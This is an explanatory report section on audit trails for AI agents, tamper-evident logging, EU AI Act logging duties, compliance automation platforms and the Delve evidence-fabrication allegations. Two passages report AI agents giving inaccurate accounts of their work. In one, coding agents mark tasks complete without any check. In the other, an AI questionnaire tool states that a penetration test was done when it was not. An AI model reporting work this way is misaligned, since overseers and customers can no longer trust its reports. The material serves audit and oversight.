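Loupe (2026) reports in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. This figure doesn't measure how rigorous the assessments are. An assessment could be a test of 59 releases or a conversation with the head of engineering.

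## Audit trails: what is recorded and how records are protected

Tarnwick needs an audit trail to re-examine the refunds the agent handled under version 6.13. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets someone reconstruct who or what took each action, when, and with whose approval. At 100,000 replies a month, the trail grows by more than 3,000 entries a day, and software writes nearly all of them.

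### One refund, field by field

On 14 May a subscriber of a phone company, one of Tarnwick's customers, complained of paying twice for a $200 annual plan. The agent found two charges, a Tarnwick employee approved the refund because it was above $100, and the payment system sent the money. A useful trail would hold these fields:

| Field | Entry for this refund | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
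| Time | Complaint at 10:42:07, payment at 10:49:31 | In what order did things happen? |
| Identity | The subscriber's account number and the agent's own login | Who asked, and which program acted? |
| Version | Agent 6.13, with the supplier's name for the model | Which model and instructions produced the decision? |
| Input | The text of the complaint | What did the subscriber claim? |
| Data retrieved | Two invoices for $200 and the refund policy, as they stood at 10:42 | What did the agent know? |
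| Tools called | Invoice search, with its results; refund request, which the payment system accepted | What did the agent do, and did it work? |
| Output | The agent's reply to the subscriber | What did the agent tell the subscriber? |
| Policy decision | Within the $200 limit but above $100, so a person must approve | Which rule applied? |
| Human approval | The reviewer's name, the decision and the time, 10:49:02 | Who accepted responsibility? |

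An auditor who picks this refund in September can follow it from complaint to payment. In June the phone company deleted the duplicate invoice while tidying its accounts, so its billing system now lists one charge and one refund. If Tarnwick had not logged the data that the agent retrieved, the auditor could still read the subscriber's claim and see that an employee agreed, but could not establish whether there were ever two charges. The agent might have corrected a mistake or paid $200 for a duplicate charge that the subscriber invented.

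Some other gaps are easier to fill. If the version were missing, the auditor could look up which version the cloud host was running at 10:42. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed model for governing companies' AI, describes a similar customer-support agent that might rely on an outdated policy and leave logs too poor to reconstruct what happened. Its minimum record for each retrieval includes the identifier and version of every source, and the decision on whether the user or agent was allowed to see it.

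The trail also needs the result of each tool call. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examines 45 real sessions in which AI agents did software work. Of the 3,548 file edits the agents requested, 40 never succeeded, and a log of requests alone would list them as done. Similarly, a logged request for a $200 refund is weak evidence that anyone received the money.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, which calls for approval records to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. These fields don't establish that the approver looked at the case. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss many failures in how people and AI systems work together, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercises. If Tarnwick also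 logged when the reviewer opened the two invoices, an auditor could more easily tell a real review from an approval clicked after four seconds.

If one agent investigated complaints and another paid refunds, each might keep its own log. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log then captures the complete decision. Tarnwick could put the same case number in every entry so that an auditor can join the logs.

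### Four layers of protection

Suppose an engineer wants to hide that a faulty version of the agent paid this refund. Tarnwick can start by separating write access to the log. The agent's software can add entries but not change or delete them, and the engineers who build the agent have no rights over the log. The log's administrator could still alter an entry as a favour to a colleague.

Cloud hosts offer write-once storage, which prevents any change or deletion before a set date, even by an administrator. An administrator could still copy the records elsewhere, edit the copy and give it to the auditor, so the auditor should read the records directly from the write-once store.

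Trusted timestamps protect against backdating. They rely on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a different one. Tarnwick sends the fingerprint to an outside timestamp service, which adds the time and signs both. An engineer who writes an evaluation report in August for a release in May cannot get a May timestamp for it. The service never sees the report, so its signature does not show that the contents are true.

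Hash chaining then links the entries by including in each one the fingerprint of the entry before it, so a change to an old entry affects every later one.

### A chain of three entries

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are too laborious to work out by hand. To illustrate the principle, this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund in dollars, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 000.

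| Entry | Refund | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 | 000 | 0 × 7 + 45 = 45 | 045 |
| 2 | $200 | 045 | 45 × 7 + 200 = 515 | 515 |
| 3 | $30 | 515 | 515 × 7 + 30 = 3,635 | 635 |

The engineer changes the refund in entry 2 from $200 to $20. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint gets 45 × 7 + 20 = 335, but the entry has 515, so the auditor knows something has changed. The engineer could replace 515 with 335, but entry 3 still lists 515 as the previous fingerprint, so the engineer would have to correct that too. The fingerprint of entry 3 would then become 375, because 335 × 7 + 30 = 2,375. In a chain of a million entries, the engineer would have to recalculate the fingerprint of every later entry.

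The toy function is easy to defeat because a refund of $1,200 in entry 2 would also give 515. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

### What a chain cannot detect

A computer can recalculate a whole chain quickly. Khan and Kumar K S wrote a chain of 42,398 events in 0.45 seconds on one laptop core. An engineer with write access could therefore change entry 2, recalculate the rest and give the auditor a chain with no visible fault. To detect this, the auditor needs an outside anchor, a copy of a recent fingerprint that Tarnwick cannot change. If Tarnwick emailed the fingerprint 635 to the auditor on the evening of 14 May, a chain with 375 in entry 3 cannot be the original.

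Deleting the newest entries requires no recalculation. If the engineer removes entry 3, the first two still match. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which proposes a system for agents that work across organisations, reports that its log has this weakness. In a short test, the checks caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time or tool, but missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Tarnwick could detect such deletions by including the number of entries in each anchor.

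*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchors on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company controls. Its evaluation covers edited, deleted and reordered entries, as well as forks, in which a company gives different histories to different people. The time between anchors affects security as well as cost. With one anchor a day, an engineer can rewrite that day's entries before they are anchored and have the false version anchored instead.

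Anchors cannot reveal events that were never logged. An auditor can look for unlogged refunds by comparing the trail with the payment company's own list. *Mandato* (2026) proposes to prevent such gaps by routing agents' tool calls through a gateway program that logs each one. Under its evaluation plan, testers would crash parts of the system and measure what share of the calls that reached a tool had a log record. The target is 100%, but there are no results yet.

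A chain also preserves false entries as well as true ones. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, all from one developer's computer, the agents marked 322 to-do items as completed after editing files. For 186 of these (57.8%), the researchers found no check between the edit and the mark. Much of that work may have been sound, but an agent's entry that it has finished a task is a claim, like a manager's signature, and an auditor needs other evidence for it.

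Chaining and signing add little delay. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that chaining took 93 times as long as adding entries to a plain list, but one processor core could record about 44,600 events a second. For a request with one tool call, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* measured about 174 microseconds for all its security checks, or about 0.02% of a model call that takes one second. It took this measurement on one laptop and did not test under heavy load. Tarnwick handles only a few thousand replies a day, so even a much slower system would be fast enough.

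### Tying the records to the system in use

An intact audit trail can still describe the wrong system, because an engineer could edit the instructions without changing the label "version 6.13". Tarnwick can prevent this by calculating a fingerprint of each version's code and instructions and recording it in the evaluation report, the approval and every log entry. Rewording even one line changes the fingerprint, so if the release software had compared fingerprints in May, it would have rejected the report for version 6.12.

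Developers can do the same with a model's weights, the numbers set during training that largely determine its behaviour. Tarnwick never receives the supplier's weights, so it can log only the version name that the supplier reports.

The server that builds each new version from source code signs a build record listing the cryptographic hashes of the inputs and outputs. An auditor can use this record to link the approved code to the software that Tarnwick released. Anyone who controls the server or its signing key could sign a false record, so the auditor also has to check who has access to them.

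Cryptographic attestation can establish what is running on a server at a given moment, which neither kind of record can do. It uses a processor with an enclave, an isolated and encrypted area that the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The processor takes fingerprints of the software in the enclave and signs them with a key that never leaves the chip. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the ones they expect.

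Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to test models when the two sides do not trust each other. A developer may refuse to hand over its weights, and an auditor may refuse to reveal the test questions in case the developer uses them to cheat. The protocol has four steps:

1. The developer and the auditor check the enclave's attestation to confirm that it is running the agreed software.
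2. The developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted tests, which only the enclave can decrypt.
3. The enclave runs the tests and publishes one overall result, with a signed statement that links it to the fingerprints of the model and the tests.
4. When a customer later sends a question, an enclave checks that it has loaded the same model. It returns the answer with a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

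The prototype ran a small Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The researchers had to compress the model to reduce its memory use. They compared the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs such models.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
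| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure they report, 21.7 times, fits the ordinary processor instead. They estimate that secure GPUs could bring the overhead down to about five times. The lower accuracy comes mostly from the compressed model and its settings rather than from the enclave, so a test of the compressed model is only approximate evidence about the full one.

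Users must also trust the company that makes the secure hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. The published score would apply to the supplier's model under the auditor's test prompts, but Tarnwick's customers use an agent that runs that model with Tarnwick's refund instructions. To attest to the agent, Tarnwick would have to run the tests with those instructions and repeat them for each new version.

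### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the systems in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Tarnwick's billing agent is probably not one of them.

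Articles 19 and 26 cover log retention. Article 19 applies to providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name. Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers have the same minimum. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires of them.

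The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for an audit. Tarnwick's certification auditor arrived in early September and asked about releases since January. A company that kept logs for only the minimum period would have had none from January or February. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, twenty times as long as the minimum for logs.

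The Act also leaves most of what logs must contain unspecified, setting a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without supporting the human oversight that the Act separately requires.

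*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes regulators as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an AI system's decisions. It cites a Chinese framework that requires operators of large models to log system and user activities. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic recording but does not address tampering, so a European company that wants protected logs should add that protection to its own controls.

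The Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament have postponed these duties from 2 August 2026, citing delays to standards and national authorities. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), so older guides may still give the original date.

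### ISO/IEC 24970

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, supplies some of the missing detail. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European Committee for Standardization's draft for comment, lists a time, source, event type, data and severity level as the likely parts of an entry. It groups the events that should trigger an entry into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The company chooses which events to log according to their risk, and must justify the choice and specify what happens when the log runs out of memory. At Tarnwick, the agent could then either stop paying refunds or keep paying them without a record.

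*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that ISO has published the text or is about to. The European version is still a final draft, and CEN plans to publish it in June 2027.

A companion European standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, links logging to the Act and is due in May 2027. Its draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that a system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Where harm is irreversible, companies would have to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take far longer than six months. Companies that follow the finished European standards should be legally presumed to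 comply with the requirements those standards cover.

### Privacy and storage

Detailed audit trails conflict with privacy because, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) puts it, "the log contains the data it aims to protect". Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records from 16 of their 45 sessions. Only 44 of those records were prompts from people. The rest were the agents' own messages and tool calls, because agents repeat secrets they come across.

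The researchers kept all message text and file contents out of their chained log. The log contained no secrets and took up a fifth of the space of the raw records. An auditor could use a log like this to confirm when Tarnwick's agent paid the refund, but could not see what the subscriber wrote or what the invoices contained, and so could not judge whether the refund was right.

Tarnwick could instead put a fingerprint of each conversation in the chain and keep the text in a separate store with tighter access. An auditor could then check that the text matches its fingerprint. If the subscriber asks for erasure and the law requires it, Tarnwick deletes the text and the chain remains intact. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) also use content fingerprints, and say that their company's product produces evidence for Articles 12, 19 and 26 without invading privacy. Fingerprints alone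 don't guarantee privacy, because anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every whole-dollar refund from $1 to $200 and see which one matches. Tarnwick can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint.

Text is cheap to store. If each of the agent's 100,000 monthly replies needs 50 kilobytes, including the documents it retrieved, Tarnwick would hold 60 gigabytes after a year, which a cloud host would store for a few dollars a month. Audio and video would cost much more. Some tools save resources by loading only part of a long session, but a limit of 2 megabytes per session would have excluded 48.1% of the data that Khan and Kumar K S collected, all of it from six long sessions. Tarnwick would do better to save space by keeping low-risk records for less time. It might keep the full record of each refund for several years, and a question about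 opening hours for a few weeks.

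## Automated evidence collection and fabricated evidence

Tarnwick's compliance manager could gather evidence for the year's 240 releases by saving a screenshot of every approval in a folder for the auditor. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) reports that collecting evidence by hand typically took companies more than a hundred hours of staff time per audit. Many companies now use a compliance automation platform, software that gathers audit evidence from their systems and maps it to the requirements of standards. Vanta, Drata and Secureframe were among the early sellers.

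### How a platform works

Tarnwick gives the platform read-only access to its cloud host, release software, ticketing system and identity system, which manages staff logins. For each system, a small program called a connector fetches settings and records on a schedule, perhaps every night. The platform then checks the data against rules and files each result under every standard it relates to.

| Source | What the connector reads | Rule | Where the result goes |
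|---|---|---|---|
| Release software | Author, approver and tested version for each release | The approver is not the author, and the tested version is the released one | SOC 2 CC8.1; ISO/IEC 42001 A.6.2.5 |
| Identity system | Active accounts, compared with the payroll list | Nobody who has left still has an account | SOC 2 CC6.2 |
| Cloud host | Settings of the log store | Nobody can delete a log entry for a year | SOC 2 CC7.2; ISO/IEC 42001 A.6.2.8 |
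| Ticketing system | Incident tickets | Each incident has an owner within a day | SOC 2 CC7.4; ISO/IEC 42001 A.8.4 |

If a rule fails, the platform opens a task for the person responsible and closes it when a later reading passes. An auditor can use this history to see that, for example, the log store allowed deletions for nine days in March.

The mapping saves Tarnwick from collecting the same record twice, but a result may cover only part of a requirement. The check in the last row confirms that incidents have owners, while A.8.4 concerns a plan for telling users about them. Some requirements are even harder to reduce to a rule. Software can confirm that Tarnwick updated its impact assessment after raising the refund limit, but a person has to judge the assessment's quality.

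A screenshot shows one setting at one moment. Someone may have changed the setting an hour later or captured the wrong account, and the date on a file in a shared folder may only be its upload date. A connector that runs nightly produces 365 dated readings a year in a consistent form. Journal of Accountancy reports that even accountants who worry about the market for these tools acknowledge this advantage.

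The method works best for settings that are either on or off. Bandara and colleagues argue that it does not extend to AI systems, because their risks also depend on behaviour that someone has to test. This is true of Tarnwick's refunds, but not of its release records, which a connector can read like any others. Bandara and colleagues propose a platform that would also search operating logs for unregistered AI systems. To protect privacy, it would not read prompts or source code, so it might find a forgotten refund agent but could not judge the agent's decisions.

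### What an auditor still has to verify

A faulty connector repeats its error every night, and a year of 365 wrong readings looks more convincing than one bad screenshot. For example, many systems split long lists into pages of, say, 100 entries. If Tarnwick's connector fetches only the first page, the platform will check only 100 of the 240 releases but report that all of them had an approval.

The auditor therefore has to verify that the query was right and that the data were complete and accurate, as with any population, by reading the query's settings and matching the releases it returned to the host's own log. The auditor can then trace several results back to the original entries in the release software. A harmless test release, approved by its own author, would show whether the platform reports a failure the next day.

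The auditor should also find out who can edit a rule, mark it as not applicable, or upload a file in place of an automated reading, because some dashboards could show the same green tick in all three cases.

Skipping these steps is tempting because the platform presents its results neatly. Moss Adams' *Understanding Various SOC 2 Tools* (2021) warns that the tools can force auditors to rely on connectors whether or not anyone has validated the data. *SOC Compliance Tools Under Scrutiny*, an article by the accounting firm AAFCPAs, says auditors must trace controls to the source systems.

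### OSCAL, a common format for evidence

Platforms often store results in formats of their own, which makes evidence hard to move between them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common format, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), and the US government's approval programme for cloud services requires it. OSCAL puts information in labelled fields that software can read. It has six kinds of document, which Tarnwick could use as follows:

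| OSCAL document | Tarnwick's version |
|---|---|
| Catalog | A library of possible controls on AI agents |
| Profile | The controls that apply to the billing agent |
| Component definition | How the release software carries out the approval control |
| Assessment plan | What to test, when and against which criteria |
| Assessment results | Which releases passed or failed, with values and times |
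| Plan of action and milestones | Repairs still to make |

NIST wrote OSCAL for security controls. In April 2026, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, proposed 16 additional properties for AI:

- Three define the test: the metric, the comparison (such as "at least") and the threshold.
- Six describe how to apply it: the severity of a failure, the stage of the system's life, whether a failure leads to a log entry, a warning or a halt, whether the test is automated, how often it runs, and whether it examines the data, the model or the whole system.
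- Four link the test to a risk, the treatment of that risk, a policy and an objective.
- Three give the grounds for the limits: what level of remaining risk is acceptable, why the threshold has its value, and whom the company consulted.

An auditor may learn most from the last three. Tarnwick's pass mark is 95%, and an auditor who found only "95%, passed" in the file would not learn why one wrong answer in twenty is acceptable when the agent handles people's money.

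The researchers also wrote software that produces these files while a model trains or runs. A developer adds a few lines around the existing code, and the software then calculates the metrics, compares them with the thresholds, and records fingerprints of the data and a list of the software components used. If a control fails, the software also writes the repair item.

The first test system was a credit scoring model trained on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. It had five controls, three on the data and two on the trained model. "Disparate impact" is the rate at which one group gets an outcome divided by the rate for another group.

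| Control | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between the two credit classes | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Disparate impact by gender | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Disparate impact by age | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy after training | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gender gap in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The age failure would have stopped training if the developer had set that control to halt. The researchers reweighted the data to reduce the gender gap, but this left the age problem in place, and the software listed it as an open repair. That listing would help an auditor, because both checks on the finished model passed and neither covered age.

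However, the gender result shows that a correctly formatted file can come from a doubtful query. Elsewhere, the study gives the underlying rates as 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail the 0.80 limit. That limit comes from the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that compares how often groups get a favourable outcome, but these rates match the shares of women and men whom the dataset labels as bad credit risks. For good credit risks, the rates are 64.84% and 72.32%, and their ratio of 0.897 passes. The study's files passed NIST's format check, but that check covers only the layout, so it cannot show which of the three figures is right.

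The accuracy limit is also less demanding than it looks. A class balance of 0.429 means about 70% of the applicants fall into the larger class. A model that put every applicant in that class could therefore be right about 70% of the time and roughly meet the limit.

The second test system used a downloaded medical imaging model that outlines 105 body structures on CT scans. The software recorded 37 evaluations, split by patients' age and gender, but the study does not report how many passed. The test is evidence that the format can handle a very different kind of model, but it does not show how well the model works for patients of different ages and genders.

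Cilla Ugarte and colleagues leave tests of language models to future work, and their software does not cover monitoring after release. They report no trial in which auditors used the files. Ugarte founded the company that develops the software, though the code is open for others to check. OSCAL programs ignore properties they do not recognise, so if Tarnwick sent its auditor a file with the new properties, an older program could open it without showing the reason for a threshold.

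### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells a compliance automation platform, of fabricating evidence and writing its clients' audit reports. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) describes working for a company that had been a client and comparing notes with people at other clients.

According to DeepDelver, Delve's platform let clients accept, with a click, ready-made risk assessments and minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. Delve allegedly marked training and security checks as done for employees at DeepDelver's company who had not completed them. It also allegedly wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance for accounting firms to sign. DeepDelver admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies, which makes the account somewhat more credible.

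The documentary evidence comes from a spreadsheet that became public in December 2025 and linked to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver examined 575 files, made up of 81 ISO 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type 2 reports had the same test procedures and conclusions, including the same missing word in a statement that there had been no security incidents. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had filled in a description of its business.

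Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports or produces fake evidence. The table lists three of the disputes and the records that could help settle them.

| Allegation | Delve's answer | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions | Independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | The auditors' working papers, and the drafts alongside the final reports |
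| Delve supplied false evidence | The documents are templates for customers to edit | Calendars, call logs and interviews with people named in the minutes |
| Most connectors only store screenshots | The platform supports more than 120 automated integrations | Logs of what each connector fetched during the audit period |

The sentence in 493 reports is weak evidence of fraud on its own. It describes a control, and Delve says that customers often adopt a fixed set of controls, so similar wording is to be expected. The identical conclusions are much harder to explain this way. All 259 Type 2 drafts stated that no customer had left during the period, and someone almost certainly wrote that before checking the facts. Even if each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers, the chance that all 259 lost none would be only about 7%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be less than one in 700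 billion.

These were drafts, so an auditor could still have tested the controls properly and rewritten the conclusions. DeepDelver alleges that the firms signed them without doing so. Delve says the customer receives a draft to edit before the auditors independently test the controls, so the two sides may agree that the draft came first but disagree about what the auditors did next.

Delve has changed its explanation of the leak. In an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduces, chief executive Karun Kaushik blamed human error for exposing a document with links to draft reports. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he later described a targeted cyberattack by someone who had bought the service under false pretences. Both explanations imply that the spreadsheet was genuine. Kaushik says the anonymous posts mix fabricated claims with data taken out of context.

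In the same statement, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. The company offered free re-audits, removed some firms from its network of auditors and halted any automation that touched audit workflows. These steps suggest that Delve saw serious weaknesses in its process, but they are not an admission of fraud. Delve also hired cybersecurity firms to investigate what had happened to its data, a separate question from whether its customers' reports were sound.

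The Tech (2026) reported that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its portfolio, which Delve's other founder described as "parting ways". Insight Partners led a $32 million investment in Delve in 2025. It appears to have deleted posts about the investment and later restored the main one, according to Tech Daily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. Investors can have many reasons to distance themselves from a company in the news, and neither step is a finding about the reports.

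The Delve case has also come up in discussion of a lawsuit against Mercor, a start-up that had suffered a data breach. The class action, filed in a federal court in California on 1 April 2026, accuses Mercor of failing to maintain basic security. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* blames Mercor's trust in fraudulent audits and treats the allegations against Delve as fact. The complaint it describes concerns Mercor's security, and its claims remain allegations until a court rules on them.

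If the allegations are true, Delve's customers may bear much of the cost. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally liable. If Tarnwick had promised its customers an independent audit and received a copied one, it could not easily shift the blame to its software supplier.

### The accounting profession's response

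In February 2026, a month before the allegations became public, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy warned about promises of "fast and easy" reports. Most of the new platform companies are not accounting firms and cannot sign a SOC 2 report, so some have built networks of firms, often small ones, to sign for them. In the article, Terry O'Brien of Schellman describes reports that are identical except for the client's logo. The article also warns that a rushed examination may rely too heavily on inquiry.

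Ethics guidance followed in April. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains how a business arrangement with a platform company can weaken an auditor's independence. Suppose an accounting firm gets most of its clients, including Tarnwick, from a platform company. The firm finds serious problems at Tarnwick and knows that a qualified opinion will annoy the platform company. Even without an explicit threat, the firm has a financial reason to be lenient.

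The guidance identifies several contract terms as risks:

- The platform company sets a fixed deadline, regardless of how much evidence the auditor needs.
- It sells the examination as part of a package and controls the auditor's fee.
- It charges the auditor for access to evidence.
- It stops the auditor from criticising it, even where the client needs to know about a problem.

Advertisements that guarantee a "clean audit" may also break the profession's rules, and the accountant is responsible for such promises even when the platform company makes them. If safeguards cannot reduce a significant threat to an acceptable level, the accountant should decline the work or withdraw.

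The AICPA is also using peer review, in which outside accountants examine a sample of a firm's engagements. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes an alert issued in May telling reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. When a firm's timelines look unreasonable or other warning signs appear, the reviewer may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners. The reviewer compares them with one another and with the previous year's reports, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests.

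If the comparison shows that the firm did not follow professional standards in all material respects, the reviewer will probably class the engagements as "nonconforming". The firm may then get a deficiency in its peer review report and have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its completed work. From 1 June 2026, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early and help them choose engagements. Subject-matter experts also check some reviewers' conclusions.

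Comparing five reports should easily expose a firm that copies everything. The comparison works less well if the firm copies only some of its reports, because the reviewer needs at least two copies to notice a match. If one report in five is a copy, a random selection of five will include two or more copies only about 26% of the time. Reviewers can improve the odds by choosing clients that came through the same platform.

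Some similarity is innocent, since two small software companies may well have the same password control. But they are unlikely to have the same number of employees, the same sampled releases and the same exceptions, so reviewers can learn more from those details than from the wording of the controls.

### Compliance documents written by AI

Language models can now write a convincing policy, risk assessment or set of minutes in seconds, so a well-written document is weaker evidence than it used to be that anyone did the work behind it. The US Food and Drug Administration addressed AI-written compliance documents in an April 2026 warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab.

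A policy states what should happen, so Tarnwick can reasonably ask a model for a first draft. But the model might write that two people must approve every release, because many companies have that rule, when Tarnwick requires only one. If managers adopt the draft without reading it closely, all 240 releases will break the company's own policy.

Minutes and test reports state what happened, so a model needs a source to write them from. It can summarise a recording of a real meeting, and an auditor can compare the summary with the recording. If there was no meeting, the minutes are fabricated evidence, whether they were written by a person, produced with a template or generated by a model. Tarnwick should keep the source material with each AI-written record and name the employee who checked it.

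Errors in one document can also spread to others. DeepDelver's company used Delve's AI tool to answer customers' security questionnaires, and the tool drew on the company's inaccurate policies. Its answers stated, for example, that the company had paid for and received a 200-hour penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into its systems). According to DeepDelver, the company had only run an automated scan. The tool answered about 70% of the questions. Kaushik cites the same figure as evidence that Delve's AI works, but it doesn't measure whether the answers were true.

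*AI Trust OS* proposes a safer arrangement, in which the language model writes only from the results of controls that have passed automated checks. This gives the model less room to invent facts. A board would still need to see which controls failed, because an accurate report of only the passing ones could mislead it.

### Checks for the reader of a report

A customer who receives Tarnwick's SOC 2 report cannot repeat the audit, but can look for signs of a careless or fabricated one. Several of these checks take only a few minutes:

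- **The firm.** Look up its licence and its latest peer review result. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) also suggests asking about any tie to a platform company. If there is one, ask who chose the auditor and who set the fee.
- **The description.** It should fit the product. If Tarnwick sells a refund agent and the description mentions only "cloud architecture including databases", someone may have copied it.
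- **The tests.** Look for populations, sample sizes and methods that suit each control. A long run of "inquired of management" means that the auditor mostly took Tarnwick's word.
- **The dates.** If the period ended on 31 December and the auditor signed on 2 January, ask how the auditor tested the final weeks.
- **The wording.** Search for a few distinctive sentences in other reports from the same firm. Identical controls may be innocent, but identical exceptions or spelling mistakes in the results need an explanation.

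The reader may also know facts that contradict the report. Suppose it states that the auditor could not test the deletion of customer data because no customer left during the year. A phone company that cancelled its contract with Tarnwick in June would know this was false. Anyone who had read about a new head of engineering could question a statement that no key staff had changed.

For an important purchase, the customer should ask for one or two original records behind the report, such as the latest penetration test or the evaluation of the agent's current version. Tarnwick may need to black out some details or show the record on a call. DeepDelver's company had a SOC 2 report that some buyers accepted without reading, but the company lost several deals when stricter buyers asked it to prove the claims in the report.

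## Audits required by law in the European Union and New York

Lawmakers have made some evidence about AI compulsory, partly because job applicants can't choose the software an employer uses to rank them and may never learn that it rejected them. A customer who doubts Tarnwick's SOC 2 report, by contrast, can buy from another company. New York City requires outside audits of certain hiring tools, and the EU requires outside audits of the largest online platforms. The EU AI Act will require companies to assess high-risk systems before selling them, though most companies will be able to do the assessment themselves.

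### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Suppose Tarnwick develops a second product, a tool that ranks job applicants for employers. Unlike the billing agent, this tool would be high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Before selling it in the EU, Tarnwick would need to complete a conformity assessment, a procedure to establish that a system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

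The 2026 amendments postponed this duty, along with the Act's logging duties, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes both dates as fixed, so Tarnwick could not count on more time if the supporting standards were late.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, which has much in common with the management system in ISO/IEC 42001. Tarnwick would need written procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reporting, among other things, and would have to set out which managers and staff are responsible for them.

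Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must explain how the tool works, where its training data came from, what its limits are and how people can oversee it. Tarnwick would also have to explain why its performance metrics suit the tool. If it measured only how often recruiters agreed with the ranking, a regulator could ask why it had not measured how often the tool put suitable applicants at the bottom. The person responsible must date and sign the test reports, so the file contains signed attestations as well as test results.

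The route to approval depends on the kind of system:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as emotion recognition, whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider (Annex VI) or an outside body (Annex VII), as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | An outside body (Annex VII) |
| All other Annex III uses, including recruitment and credit scoring | The provider (Annex VI) |
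| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under existing safety law, often an outside body |

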